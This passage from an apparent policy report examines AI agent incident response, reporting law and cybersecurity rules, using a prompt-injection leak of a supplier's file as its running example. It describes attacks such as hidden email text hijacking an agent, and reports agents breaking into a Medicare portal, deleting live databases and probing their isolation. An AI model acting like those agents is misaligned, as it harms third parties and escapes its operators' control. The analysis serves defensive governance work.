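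The approach adds to the ordinary incident-response process in NIST's general guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. The October practices build on the same guide but put more weight on stopping and containing agents, which is unsurprising after the summer's escapes. The Japanese institute worries more about businesses that stop too much. It also proposes that an AI system should eventually judge the cause and extent of an incident, although that system could share the faults of the one it judges. The institute has no measurements of how well any of this works.

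*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) measured an automatic response to incidents. In this system, a developer writes rules in plain language, each specifying a tool that triggers the rule, a condition to check and a remedy. For example, a rule might have the agent check, whenever it runs code, whether a sensitive file has ended up in an unprotected folder and, if so, delete the copy. The agent checks the condition after every relevant step. If the condition holds, the agent applies the remedy, abandons its task and writes a new rule to block similar plans in future.

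They tested three kinds of agent, all using GPT-5, on tasks designed to cause harm. The table adds up their results by category.

| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Average time to check and repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 567 | 96% | All 122 that were reversible | 17 seconds |
| Simulated household | 143 | 100% | 94% | 31 seconds |
| Web browser | 47 | 94% | 91% | 38 seconds |

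These times are far shorter than any person could manage. However, nearly four-fifths of the coding agent's incidents were irreversible, such as posting a sensitive file online, and in those cases AIR could only try to prevent a repeat. AIR checks for an incident after the agent acts, so it would work best for the procurement agent if payments were delayed so that the money could still be recovered.

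The agent also judges its own conduct. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest referring uncertain cases to people. An attacker who has deceived the model about a payment may well also deceive it when it checks its own actions. The researchers did not test attacks adapted to AIR. Safe tasks took about 40% longer with AIR in the two settings where they measured this.

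AIR raised no false alarms in 85 safe tasks, but 27 of the 35 browser tasks failed for other reasons, and a true false-alarm rate of 3.5% per task would still produce none in 85 about one time in twenty. At that rate, an agent that handles 320 invoices a day would be interrupted needlessly about 11 times a day.

### Automatic shutdown and false alarms

Whether to stop an agent automatically depends on how often the alerts are real and what each kind of mistake costs. Let *q* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that an immediate stop prevents compared with waiting for a person, and *C* the cost of a needless stop. Stopping at once is worthwhile if

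*q × L > (1 − q) × C*

which is the same as *q* > *C* / (*L* + *C*).

Suppose a clerk needs an hour to check an alert about the procurement agent. With a €500 cap per payment and 40 payments an hour, waiting could cost €20,000. If freezing payments for an hour costs €200 in staff time, the freeze pays for itself when at least 1% of alerts are real. If the automatic response instead shut down every company agent that uses the same model, including those in the warehouse, at a cost of €5,000, at least 25% of alerts would have to be real to justify it.

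In the monitoring example, 0.9% of one detector's alerts were real, rising to 45% among those that an independent second check confirmed. At those rates, freezing payments on the first alert would roughly break even, but a complete shutdown should wait for the second check. If payments already have an eight-hour delay, the company loses nothing by waiting an hour for the clerk's check and needs neither measure in the meantime.

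The formula leaves out two dangers. If the agent often stops needlessly, staff may switch off the automatic response and not have it when they need it. An attacker who discovers what triggers a shutdown can also cause one, perhaps by sending an obviously hostile email just before the end of the month. Both are reasons to keep the automatic step small and easy to reverse.

Stopping an agent can also be unsafe. OpenAI's 30-minute rule is easy to justify because OpenAI loses little more than computing time when it pauses a doubtful test. But if an agent helps run a hospital ward or a power station, a sudden stop may cause injuries. Its operator would do better to have it switch automatically to a limited mode, in which it can still raise alarms and show readings but a person makes every change.

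## Reporting incidents to victims, authorities and the public

After the company stops its agent, people outside the company still need to know what happened. Suppose a sentence hidden in an email makes the procurement agent send an attacker the company's file on one supplier, a sole trader who repairs valves. The file contains her bank details, her home address and her confidential prices. The company confirms the leak at 9:00 on Monday 7 December 2026.

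### What a report is for

The company needs to tell the supplier first, because the attacker could write to her other customers that same afternoon, posing as her, and ask them to pay into a new account. If the company phones her within hours, she can warn them. She needs to know what leaked and what to do about it, but not which model the agent was running.

A national cybersecurity agency can warn other companies and connect this attack with similar ones. To do this, it needs the attacker's address, the wording of the hidden sentence, and the names of the model and tools. Reporting within a day or two is often soon enough, and rough facts are useful if the company corrects them later.

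To avoid the same failure, other operators and researchers need the whole chain of events, including why the agent could email a stranger. They can wait weeks for this and don't need anyone's name.

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should first decide what actions and decisions a report is meant to drive, because this determines the report's deadline and the questions it must answer. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework* (2023) similarly asks authorities to specify whether a requirement is meant to help them spot trends, warn likely targets or respond to an attack. NIST's slides for a May 2026 workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, distinguish formal notification of a government body from the continuous exchange of knowledge among developers,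 researchers and governments.

A single report serves these purposes badly. If the company waits to report until it understands the cause, the supplier's customers may already have paid the attacker.

### One leak, seven sets of rules

Suppose the company is a medium-sized machinery maker in the European Union. The table applies four European and three American sets of rules, as they stand in December 2026, to its leak. The deadlines generally start when the reporting organisation becomes aware of the incident.

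| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | First deadline | Status | Does it cover this leak? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to national authorities | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Applies since August 2026, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 | No, because paying invoices is probably not a high-risk use |
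| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of the most capable models that signed it, to the EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days, with 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | Voluntary, published in July 2025 | Probably not |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices, to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency | 24 hours, then 72 hours | Reporting duties apply since 11 September 2026 | Possibly, but the duty falls on the software's maker |
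| NIS2 | Organisations in listed sectors, to a national authority or response team | 24 hours, then 72 hours | In force through national laws | Only if the incident is "significant" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's emergency office | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | 72 hours | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | No |
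| US rule on critical infrastructure | Critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours, or 24 hours after a ransom payment | Still pending in late September 2026 | No |

NIS2 is the closest match. It covers medium-sized machinery makers and requires them to report significant incidents, which are those that can seriously disrupt the organisation's services, cost it a lot of money or cause considerable damage to others. The company might decide that one supplier's file doesn't meet this threshold. If not, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday, a fuller notification by 9:00 on Thursday and a final report within a month of that notification.

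Even then, NIS2 does not clearly help the supplier. It tells organisations to warn the recipients of their services where appropriate, but she sells to the company and receives no service from it. Her best protection is the General Data Protection Regulation, which requires the company to tell her without undue delay if the leak poses a high risk to her. It also gives the company 72 hours to notify the data protection authority, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. (The European Commission has proposed extending this to 96 hours.)

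These duties exist because she is a person. If she had traded as a limited company and the file had held only prices and a business account number, it would have contained little or no personal data. She would then depend on her contract for notice. Morgan Lewis' *Keys to Success in Cyber Incident Response in 2026* (2026), a law firm's advice to companies, lists contractual notice duties, state breach laws and class actions among the things companies face after an incident. A small supplier may never have negotiated a notice clause.

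The Cyber Resilience Act could apply to whoever sold the company its harness, though it mostly excludes services that customers only use online. Its reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and it defines a vulnerability broadly enough that an agent's susceptibility to planted text (prompt injection) might count. The maker's final report is due 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available. That deadline suits flaws that can be fixed, such as a faulty login page, but prompt injection may only ever be mitigated, so the maker could submit its final report while the model is still as easy to deceive as before.

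The AI laws fail to cover the leak for a different reason. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that Article 73 requires a report when harm occurs, not for a compromise alone. The harms it lists are death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of duties that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. EchoLeak, a prompt injection against a commercial AI assistant that needed no click from the user, would be reportable only if it led to one of these. A provider that builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

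Pustozerova and colleagues call the code of practice the most operationally detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. But it applies to model providers, and the company's provider may never learn that the agent leaked a file. SB 53 sets an even higher threshold for reporting. Most of its incident categories involve death, injury or a catastrophic risk, and the remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

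The American rule on critical infrastructure would cover ordinary cyberattacks, including those on agents. Congress passed the underlying law in 2022, but *US*, a feature published on 28 September, reported that key details of the rule remained uncertain (Poireault, 2026). The table shows the deadlines CISA proposed, as listed by Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy.

### The voluntary American practices

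The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA ends by recommending that developers coordinate with affected parties (practice 8), notify government (practice 9) and share information publicly (practice 10). These practices match the three purposes well, and the agencies put affected parties first.

The guidance also covers events that the AI laws leave out. An event can be a control incident even if it causes no death or injury and affects no outsider. The agencies' examples include an agent that contacts external parties or makes financial transactions without authority. Victims could also use the channel for outside reports mentioned earlier.

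But an attacker directed the agent in the supplier's case, so it is not a control incident. The usual cybersecurity rules apply, with the gaps just described.

Parnes's criticism that the document leaves victims dangerously exposed has a point about enforcement. If a developer doesn't notify a victim, the victim cannot enforce a voluntary practice, and may not know that there is anything to complain about. The agencies have yet to settle the severity scale, which would at least give developers a common standard for when to notify. The agencies also seem to know that it is unclear who is responsible for what. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which announces a report on the May workshop of more than 400 participants, lists future tasks that include sharing incident information and clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users.

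### The Medicare portal

An incident in Australia shows what can happen when no rule clearly specifies whom a developer should notify. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, which the agency Services Australia runs.

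Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the next three months from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government tabled in parliament in November.

| Date (2026) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident internally | 54 |
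| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia at 2:42 am | 83 |
| 11 September | Cybersecurity staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm that the vulnerability is real | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 24 September | The public knows | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident 54 days after it happened, in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and told the victim, Services Australia, 29 days later. A 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, when OpenAI found the incident, would have required it to tell Services Australia by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. No deadline that starts at awareness would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI needed better monitoring to find the incident sooner.

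The delay prolonged a security risk even if the agent did no damage. OpenAI explained in its email that the model had made the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. Until Services Australia learned this, anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it.

The email's content was reasonable for a report to a victim. It described what the model had read, admitted that the model had created a small test file on the server, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. It also said OpenAI had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials. Services Australia had to take much of this on trust at first. An agency that kept logs for only 60 days would no longer have had its own June logs to check the email against.

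OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and sent the email to the wrong address, one meant for tip-offs from the public, where it waited for about 35 hours. A phone call to the agency's 24-hour security centre would probably have been faster. Services Australia was then slow to act, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out nine days after the email was sent.

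*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's response. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that no personal information was believed to have been accessed at that stage. In the tabled messages, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Their concern shows why coordination with victims should come before a public statement. It also shows a risk of coordinating first, because a government that is itself the victim may prefer to delay telling the public.

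None of the seven sets of rules clearly required OpenAI to tell Services Australia. Under the code of practice, any report would have gone to Brussels, and under SB 53, to an office in California. Nobody had died, and the American practices did not exist until a month later. If they had existed, OpenAI would have known from practice 8 whom to tell, but it could still have taken 29 days to write to them.

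### Looking back through old tests

Anthropic has also reviewed its past cybersecurity evaluations and disclosed incidents from them. Pustozerova and colleagues cite these incidents and OpenAI's as cases in which agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to external systems. Johnson reports that many researchers at the leading companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have happened over the summer of 2026.

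The scale of testing makes this plausible. If one run in 100 million reached an outside organisation, two billion runs would contain 20 such incidents. The victims may not have noticed them, or may have blamed ordinary hackers. Hugging Face might have done the same if its staff had not recognised the work of AI agents.

Disclosures of this kind give developers a reason not to search their records. Finding an old incident starts any legal deadline for reporting it and invites criticism for the delay, and a developer that never looks avoids both. A law could correct this by requiring periodic reviews, or by treating developers more leniently when they find and report an incident themselves than when a victim discovers it first. Under either change, developers would still have to report any incident they found. A public post about past incidents mainly helps other developers learn, so each affected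 organisation still needs its own notification.

### What a report on an agent should contain

An ordinary breach report describes an attacker, a weakness and a damaged system. Such a report leaves out most of the explanation when an agent is hijacked, because the harm may come from a long sequence of steps that were each allowed. In a September 2026 paper, Pustozerova and a co-editor used input from 23 experts in universities and industry to list what a report should include. The table applies some of their items to the leaked supplier file.

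| Item | What the company would report |
|---|---|
| Messages and reasoning | The full exchange, including the text the model wrote before it sent the file |
| Source of outside data | The email with the hidden sentence, and when it arrived |
| Autonomy by design | The agent may email known suppliers without approval |
| Autonomy in practice | It emailed an unknown address, and nobody had to approve this |
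| Tools available and tools used | It could use email, the finance system and the file store, and it used email and the file store |
| Identity and delegation | A clerk started the task, and the agent acted under its own identity |
| Agents by design and in practice | The plan had two agents, and a third took part |
| Communication | Every message between those agents, and the protocol versions they used |

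Several items in an incident report come in pairs, one describing what the agent was designed to do and the other what happened. The difference is often the most useful part. For example, if an agent emailed strangers when it was never supposed to, a control failed. If it was allowed to email them, the company gave it too much freedom, and other companies with the same settings have the same problem.

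Some incidents will be hard to report this way. The fault can lie in how components interact, even when each one works as intended. The experts also could not settle how much activity before and after an event investigators need to see. People may also disagree about what happened. For example, a clerk may remember approving an ordinary summary, while the log shows an approved file transfer.

The list is a preliminary proposal. Nobody has tested whether it helps investigators reach better conclusions, and its editors leave open which items should be compulsory. A company could not complete it in 24 hours. It would make more sense to ask for a few facts on the first day, such as what leaked, the attacker's address and the model's name, and for the rest once the service is running again.

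### When the report is a risk

Reporting all this information could cause a second incident. The full list includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, and anyone who read a working token in the report could use it to get the same access as the agent. A company can avoid this by cancelling each token and listing a reference number in its place.

Pustozerova and colleagues describe less obvious dangers of incident reporting. An attacker might break into a system to force its owner to file a report, hoping that the report will reveal trade secrets. Publishing only totals offers some protection, but false reports can defeat it. For example, if an authority publishes the number of incidents in a category once it has at least five, a competitor could file four invented reports. If a total of five then appears, the competitor knows that one real company in that category has had an incident.

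Incident reports can also spread the attack. The supplier's case file has to include the hidden sentence because investigators need it. If the authority uses an AI agent to sort incoming reports, that agent will read the sentence too. Attackers who know what a reporting scheme records may also design attacks that it would not record.

The paper mainly proposes logging a lot and disclosing little, with different versions of the report for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and for a court. Standard reports would use fixed categories instead of free text, each broad enough to include a fair number of incidents. This protects privacy but makes it hard to report a completely new kind of attack, which would be alone in its category and which other operators most need to hear about.

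### Evidence that reporting works

The best evidence concerns notices to victims. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti compared American states that adopted breach notification laws at different times. They estimated that the laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. This modest effect could come from victims who protect themselves or from companies that improve their security to avoid the embarrassment of notifying people. The study is not direct evidence about agents. A warning might do more in the supplier's case, because she has one specific fraud to prevent and a short list of customers to phone.

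Aviation is the usual model for reporting incidents so that others can learn from them. Pustozerova and colleagues cite the EU's Regulation 376/2014, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details, and protects people who report honest mistakes from punishment. The regulation shows that a system can require people to report incidents and still treat them leniently. The aviation example is weaker evidence that reports prevent accidents, because better aircraft, training and air traffic control have also made flying safer.

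Aviation also has advantages that AI lacks. Pilots share the danger with their passengers, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into someone else's portal may suffer only embarrassment. Aviation's lessons about a valve or a runway also stay true for years. What is learned about one AI model may become outdated when the provider replaces it, although lessons about permissions should last longer.

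### Too many reports, or too few

Companies have reasons not to disclose incidents. The Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* (2022) lists financial cost, damage to reputation and possible liability. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* claims that compulsory information-sharing tends to make institutions share less, especially without adequate protection from liability. The Chamber represents the businesses that would have to report, and aviation is a counterexample to its general claim. The point about liability is more persuasive. If a frank report can become the main evidence in a lawsuit against the company, its lawyers will make sure the report reveals very little.

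Australia's Limited Use regime is a partial remedy. IC3's *Communicating Under Pressure* (2026), a guide for service providers, says the regime may limit how the Australian government uses information that a company gives to the national cybersecurity centre. Such a rule can protect the report without excusing the conduct it describes, so the supplier could still sue over the leak.

Governments also make reporting harder than it needs to be. Healey cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites, and only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. India requires reports within six hours. The people filling in these forms during an incident may also be the ones trying to stop the agent. CISA revised its form in November 2026 to cut duplicate questions and help analysts decide which reports to read first (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident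 form to spot attacks that might be linked*).

The software industry wants fewer reports. BSA's *10 Principles for Cyber Incident Reporting Harmonization Around the Globe* (2025) asks governments to prioritise incidents of national or international significance. This would spare companies a lot of paperwork, but the theft of the supplier's file would never qualify. If the same theft happened at 50 other companies and each looked only at its own loss, none of those thefts would qualify either, even though a campaign against 51 companies might well be significant.

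When an authority receives more reports than its staff can read, it is much more likely to miss such a campaign if the campaign is small. Suppose it receives 2,000 reports a day and staff read a random 200. The chance that they read at least two reports from the same campaign, and so can notice the resemblance, is about 97% if the campaign accounts for 50 of the day's reports, but only about 8% if it accounts for five. Software could compare every report if each included the attacker's account number or the exact wording of the hidden sentence in its own field, so a few well-chosen fields are more useful than a long description.

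### What to publish

Attackers read public reports too. With static software, developers usually fix the flaw, give users time to install the patch and then publish the details. That would have worked for the Medicare portal, where the weakness was in an ordinary server. But no patch will make the sentence that deceived the procurement agent harmless everywhere, and an attack that works on one model often works on others.

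The company should phone the supplier first. It could then publish that the leak was possible because one agent could both read supplier files and email new addresses. Other operators could check for that combination the same day, and an attacker would learn little from it. The company should send the exact sentence that triggered the leak privately to the model provider and the national authority, which can test other models against it.

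## Whether existing cybersecurity rules are enough

None of the seven sets of reporting rules covered the leak of the supplier's file. But reporting is only one of the duties that cybersecurity rules impose, and a gap there does not prove that the others are inadequate. Governments, companies and researchers agree on many of the technical facts about agents but disagree about whether those facts justify new rules.

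### Three positions

One position is that agents are IT systems and should fall under existing IT rules. ASD's ACSC and its partners give two reasons. Agents run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, so they face many of the usual threats. And as companies build AI throughout their operations, AI risks become harder to distinguish from other risks. A separate discipline for AI security would also cut agents off from methods that already work, such as access management and layered defences. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports similar views among security professionals. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, said companies could monitor agents and restrict their permissions with some loss of capability and speed, which he called "a familiar cybersecurity challenge".

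Others argue that agents need rules of their own. The think tank CNAS told NIST that many of the security questions are old, but that an organisation using an agent has to trust the agent's judgment as well as its execution. CNAS thinks the field lacks mature frameworks for this. The Foundation for American Innovation proposed a new rule that would limit the most powerful hacking capabilities to users with suitable expertise, internal controls and traceability. AI companies already restrict access in this way, but each has its own opaque criteria, and approval from one doesn't carry over to another.

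The most cautious position, which the six agencies share, is to keep agents out of important systems until standards mature. The agencies point to gaps in security tools, immature standards, and governance methods that were designed for people and don't always work for agents. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises a numerical version of the argument that Princeton researchers gave NIST, which is that critical infrastructure needs reliability of between 99.9% and 99.999%. At 320 invoices a day, an agent with 99.9% reliability makes a mistake about every three days, and one with 99.999% reliability about every 312 days.

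The agencies' two views are compatible. A hospital that assesses an agent under its ordinary security rules may well conclude that the agent should not have access to patients' records. It is less clear what would count as a mature standard, and therefore how long organizations should wait for one.

### What commenters told NIST

NIST's request for comments in January 2026 drew responses from more than 930 organisations and individuals, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Wallsten and Oh Lam, of the Technology Policy Institute, counted more than 80 of the responses as substantive. In their summary for NIST (AI 800-5), Riggs and colleagues reported that commenters widely agreed that agents pose new threats and that security concerns are holding back adoption. Commenters wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

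Wallsten and Oh Lam found that commenters, including Amazon and Microsoft, most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks instead of building a parallel one. Commenters made this request even though they treated agents as categorically different from both ordinary software and chatbots, because agents combine unpredictable reasoning, delegated authority, lasting memory and fast action.

The disagreements were mostly about particulars:

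- Many commenters wanted agents to have verifiable identities, but several promoted their own technology as the foundation.
- Anthropic and Microsoft argued that the existing federal definition of an incident does not fit an authorised agent that causes harm.
- Cognition AI, which makes coding agents, wanted each agent to have its own virtual machine. The more common containers share the core of the host's operating system, so one flaw there can expose everything on the machine.
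- ACT, which represents app developers, warned that guidance written with the largest companies in mind could shut out small ones.

Many of the commenters build or sell agents, or security products for them. Their agreement that NIST should extend what exists is useful evidence of what industry would accept, but weaker evidence of what would protect small suppliers, who are unlikely to have written to NIST.

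The response to a NIST draft shows how hard it is to tell where AI changes cybersecurity risk and where existing practices are enough. In the first draft of *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, which applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025) wrote "standard cybersecurity practices apply" wherever they had found nothing specific to AI. Encrypting a model's weights, for example, is no different from encrypting any other stored data. The draft drew more than 1,400 comments. NIST's *Discussion Essay* (2026) reports that some readers found the phrase ambiguous and thought it could hide the places where AI does change the risk. NIST preferred to replace it with "No AI-specific cybersecurity program considerations were identified", which leaves open the possibility that some may be identified later.

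### Do familiar controls cover the known incidents?

If agents are IT systems, ordinary controls should have prevented or limited most of the harm so far. The table applies this test to seven incidents, six of them discussed earlier. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) describes the seventh, in which a coding agent deleted the live databases of the company PocketOS in April 2026.

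| Incident | Familiar control that could have limited it | What that control leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Short-lived tokens tied to their rightful user | Little that is specific to agents |
| LiteLLM | Fixed software versions | Little that is specific to agents |
| PocketOS | No right to delete live data, and separate backups | The agent may misjudge other tasks |
| Gym bookings | A permission check in the gym's own system | The assistant may look for another way round the rules |
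| Hugging Face | Well-tested isolation, and a pause after the June alert | Agents search for flaws in the isolation |
| Medicare portal | Blocked network access at OpenAI, or a patch at Services Australia | OpenAI did not notice for 54 days |
| AI Village's invented contact list | A check against an original source | Agents treat one another's errors as evidence |

Familiar controls work well here. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA also support this view, although the agencies wrote them partly because agents raise new problems. Nine of the ten technical controls in the first practice cite an existing cybersecurity publication. The exception is the control to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits.

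Pirch and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by comparing agents with operating systems. Each of the four agents they examined used only some of the available protections, so a developer could make a safer agent by combining those protections. But they found that isolating an agent's tools is not enough, because trusted and untrusted text must also be kept separate inside the agent.

*AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) describes an interview in which Erin Kenneally said that standard cyber controls did not help in 92% of AI incidents. This suggests that existing rules may not be enough, but Kenneally's company sells insurers evidence about AI risk, so it benefits if the usual evidence looks inadequate. The figure also depends heavily on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD's definition, for example, includes violations of rights,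 and a firewall cannot stop a recruitment tool from discriminating.

The table is biased in the other direction because people mostly discover incidents with conventional tools, which are more likely to detect conventional incidents. A hijacked agent that makes small payments within its limits could go unnoticed for years and be missing from any such list. The known cases therefore support applying existing controls first, but they can't show that those controls are sufficient.

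### Who is responsible for the links between agents

The six agencies advise operators to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their own policies. This works inside one company because, if the procurement agent misleads the budgeting agent, the same chief executive is responsible for both.

It works less well for the earlier example of a worm that spreads between companies, especially if they deal through a marketplace. The supplier is responsible for its agent, the company for its own, the marketplace for its message formats, and each software maker for its product. Each may have followed the rules that apply to it, but none has a duty to watch for the same text spreading through everyone's messages. The framework by Reid and colleagues also identifies the risks that nobody is currently responsible for.

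Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue in *Who Governs the Machine?* that part of the problem is the slow pace of lawmaking. Legislators write rules for the AI that exists at the time, so the rules focus too much on older systems and too little on agents' tools and on accountability among several agents. They also argue that most organisations cannot say what their AI systems can access, who is responsible for harm, or whether obeying one country's rules creates liability in another.

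Contracts could fill some of these gaps. The marketplace could require every participant to accept responsibility for what its agent sends and to keep logs that the others can request. In an open environment there is no such contract, and the company may not know which country the other agent's operator is in. The case for relying on existing rules is therefore much weaker for links between organisations than for controls inside one.

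### Can an auditor check a system that keeps changing?

Many security rules rely on someone checking compliance. To be 95% confident that the procurement agent makes mistakes on fewer than one invoice in 1,000, an auditor would need to see about 3,000 correct invoices in a row, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 5%. The agent processes that many in under ten working days. For fewer than one mistake in 100,000, the auditor would need about 300,000 correct invoices, which would take the agent almost four years to process. The model provider would probably have replaced the model by then, and the auditor would have to start counting again.

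Simulated invoices would speed this up, but the result would apply only to similar invoices, and the auditor might not be able to reproduce a failure.

The ordinary code around the agent is easier to audit. If the finance system rejects any payment above €500, an auditor can read the rule, try a payment of €501 and confirm that the agent's credentials cannot change the setting. The result stays valid when the model or its memory changes. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, CrowdStrike and other commenters told NIST that agents need at least one layer of fixed rules outside the model. The commenters argued for this on security grounds, but it would also give auditors something stable to check.

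An audit of this kind cannot show that the agent chooses the right supplier or gives sensible advice. For jobs where the main danger is bad judgement that no cap or permission can contain, changes to the system remain a serious obstacle to certification.

### What the main instruments require

The table compares the main laws, standards and guidelines, apart from their reporting duties.

| Instrument | Whom it covers | Is it mandatory? | Main security requirements | What it says about agents |
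|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life | Nothing specific, but it covers agents with high-risk uses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of software and connected devices | Yes, with the main duties from December 2027 | Secure default settings, a limited attack surface and security updates | Nothing specific |
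| NIS2 | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors | Yes, through national laws | Risk management, access control, supply-chain security and business continuity | Nothing specific |
| UK code of practice for AI cybersecurity | Developers and operators of AI systems | No | 13 principles, including minimal permissions and new security tests after major updates | No separate duties |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Organisations that adopt it | No, unless a contract or law requires it | The UK code's principles, as a European standard | No separate duties |
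| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organisations that deploy agents | No | Limits on risk before deployment, human accountability, technical controls and informed users | Written specifically for agents |
| NIST's Cyber AI Profile | Any organisation | No, and still a draft | AI-specific advice within the Cybersecurity Framework | NIST is expanding this part |
| NIST's control overlays | Users of NIST's security control catalogue, which US federal agencies must follow | Not finished | A selection of controls for each kind of AI system | NIST plans one overlay for single agents and one for groups |
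| China's amended Cybersecurity Law | Mainly operators of networks in China | Yes, since January 2026 | General network security duties, with new provisions on AI | Nothing specific in the main AI provision |

The binding instruments contain no duties written for agents, and the only framework in the table written for agents, Singapore's, is voluntary. NIS2 still requires the procurement company, as a medium-sized machinery maker, to control access to its systems and plan for disruption, with no exception for users that are AI models. But the company has to work out for itself how to apply those duties to an agent.

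Article 15 fits agents fairly well. It requires measures against attackers who poison data or craft inputs that make a model err, and the second of these reasonably describes prompt injection. It also requires resilience to errors and faults, so it can cover harm that no attacker caused. However, what it requires in practice depends largely on the word "appropriate", and the technical standards that will define it are unfinished. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* reports that some were in public consultation in spring 2026 while others were going through final approval.

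The article also applies to few agents. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists the stand-alone high-risk fields, which include biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. An agent that pays invoices or writes software usually falls outside them. Some of the AI Act's transparency duties do apply to ordinary agents, and lawmakers did not defer those for systems that interact directly with people, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The procurement agent's maker may therefore have to ensure that a supplier's staff know they are writing to an AI, but this would not stop the agent from paying a false invoice.

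The Cyber Resilience Act fits AI agents less well. It bars makers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. If susceptibility to prompt injection counts as such a vulnerability, a literal reading would bar the sale of any software built around a current language model. But the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, so a regulator could accept a product whose other controls make injection hard to exploit. The Act also treats a high-risk AI system that meets its requirements as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, so a regulator's reading of the requirement would affect both laws.

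US guidelines have been slow to cover AI agents. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported criticism that the draft Cyber AI Profile had no guidance for systems in which one AI directs another, and NIST held a working session on agents the following May. NIST's project page on SP 800-53 control overlays for AI systems shows that this work was public by August 2025. In October 2026, the page still listed no draft of either agent overlay, only an outline for predictive AI.

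According to Kurtz and Krawiecka, China's amended law reaches further beyond its borders than before, and companies that operate in several regions also face conflicts between the European, American and Chinese frameworks that they can manage but not remove. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for limiting AI systems' permissions and controlling their deployment.

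### Voluntary guidance or binding duties

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that no one yet knows which security approaches work best. TechNet, a technology trade group, told NIST that premature mandates "could freeze security approaches in place." The American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute asked for voluntary guidance that does not prescribe a technology. Experience with prompt injection supports their position. A law written in early 2025 might have required companies to keep paying for one of the detectors that Nasr and colleagues later defeated.

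TechNet offered aviation as a model because aviation regulators set standards for outcomes instead of dictating designs. The comparison supports flexible rules but not voluntary ones, since an airline may not fly an aircraft that fails the standard, whatever its design.

Slowness is also a weaker argument against laws than it seems, because voluntary guidance has been slow too. The EU postponed its main rules for high-risk AI by 16 months, partly because the supporting standards were late, and NIST has worked on its voluntary overlays for agents for more than a year without publishing a draft. Most of the delay seems to come from working out what good practice is, which both laws and voluntary guidance require.

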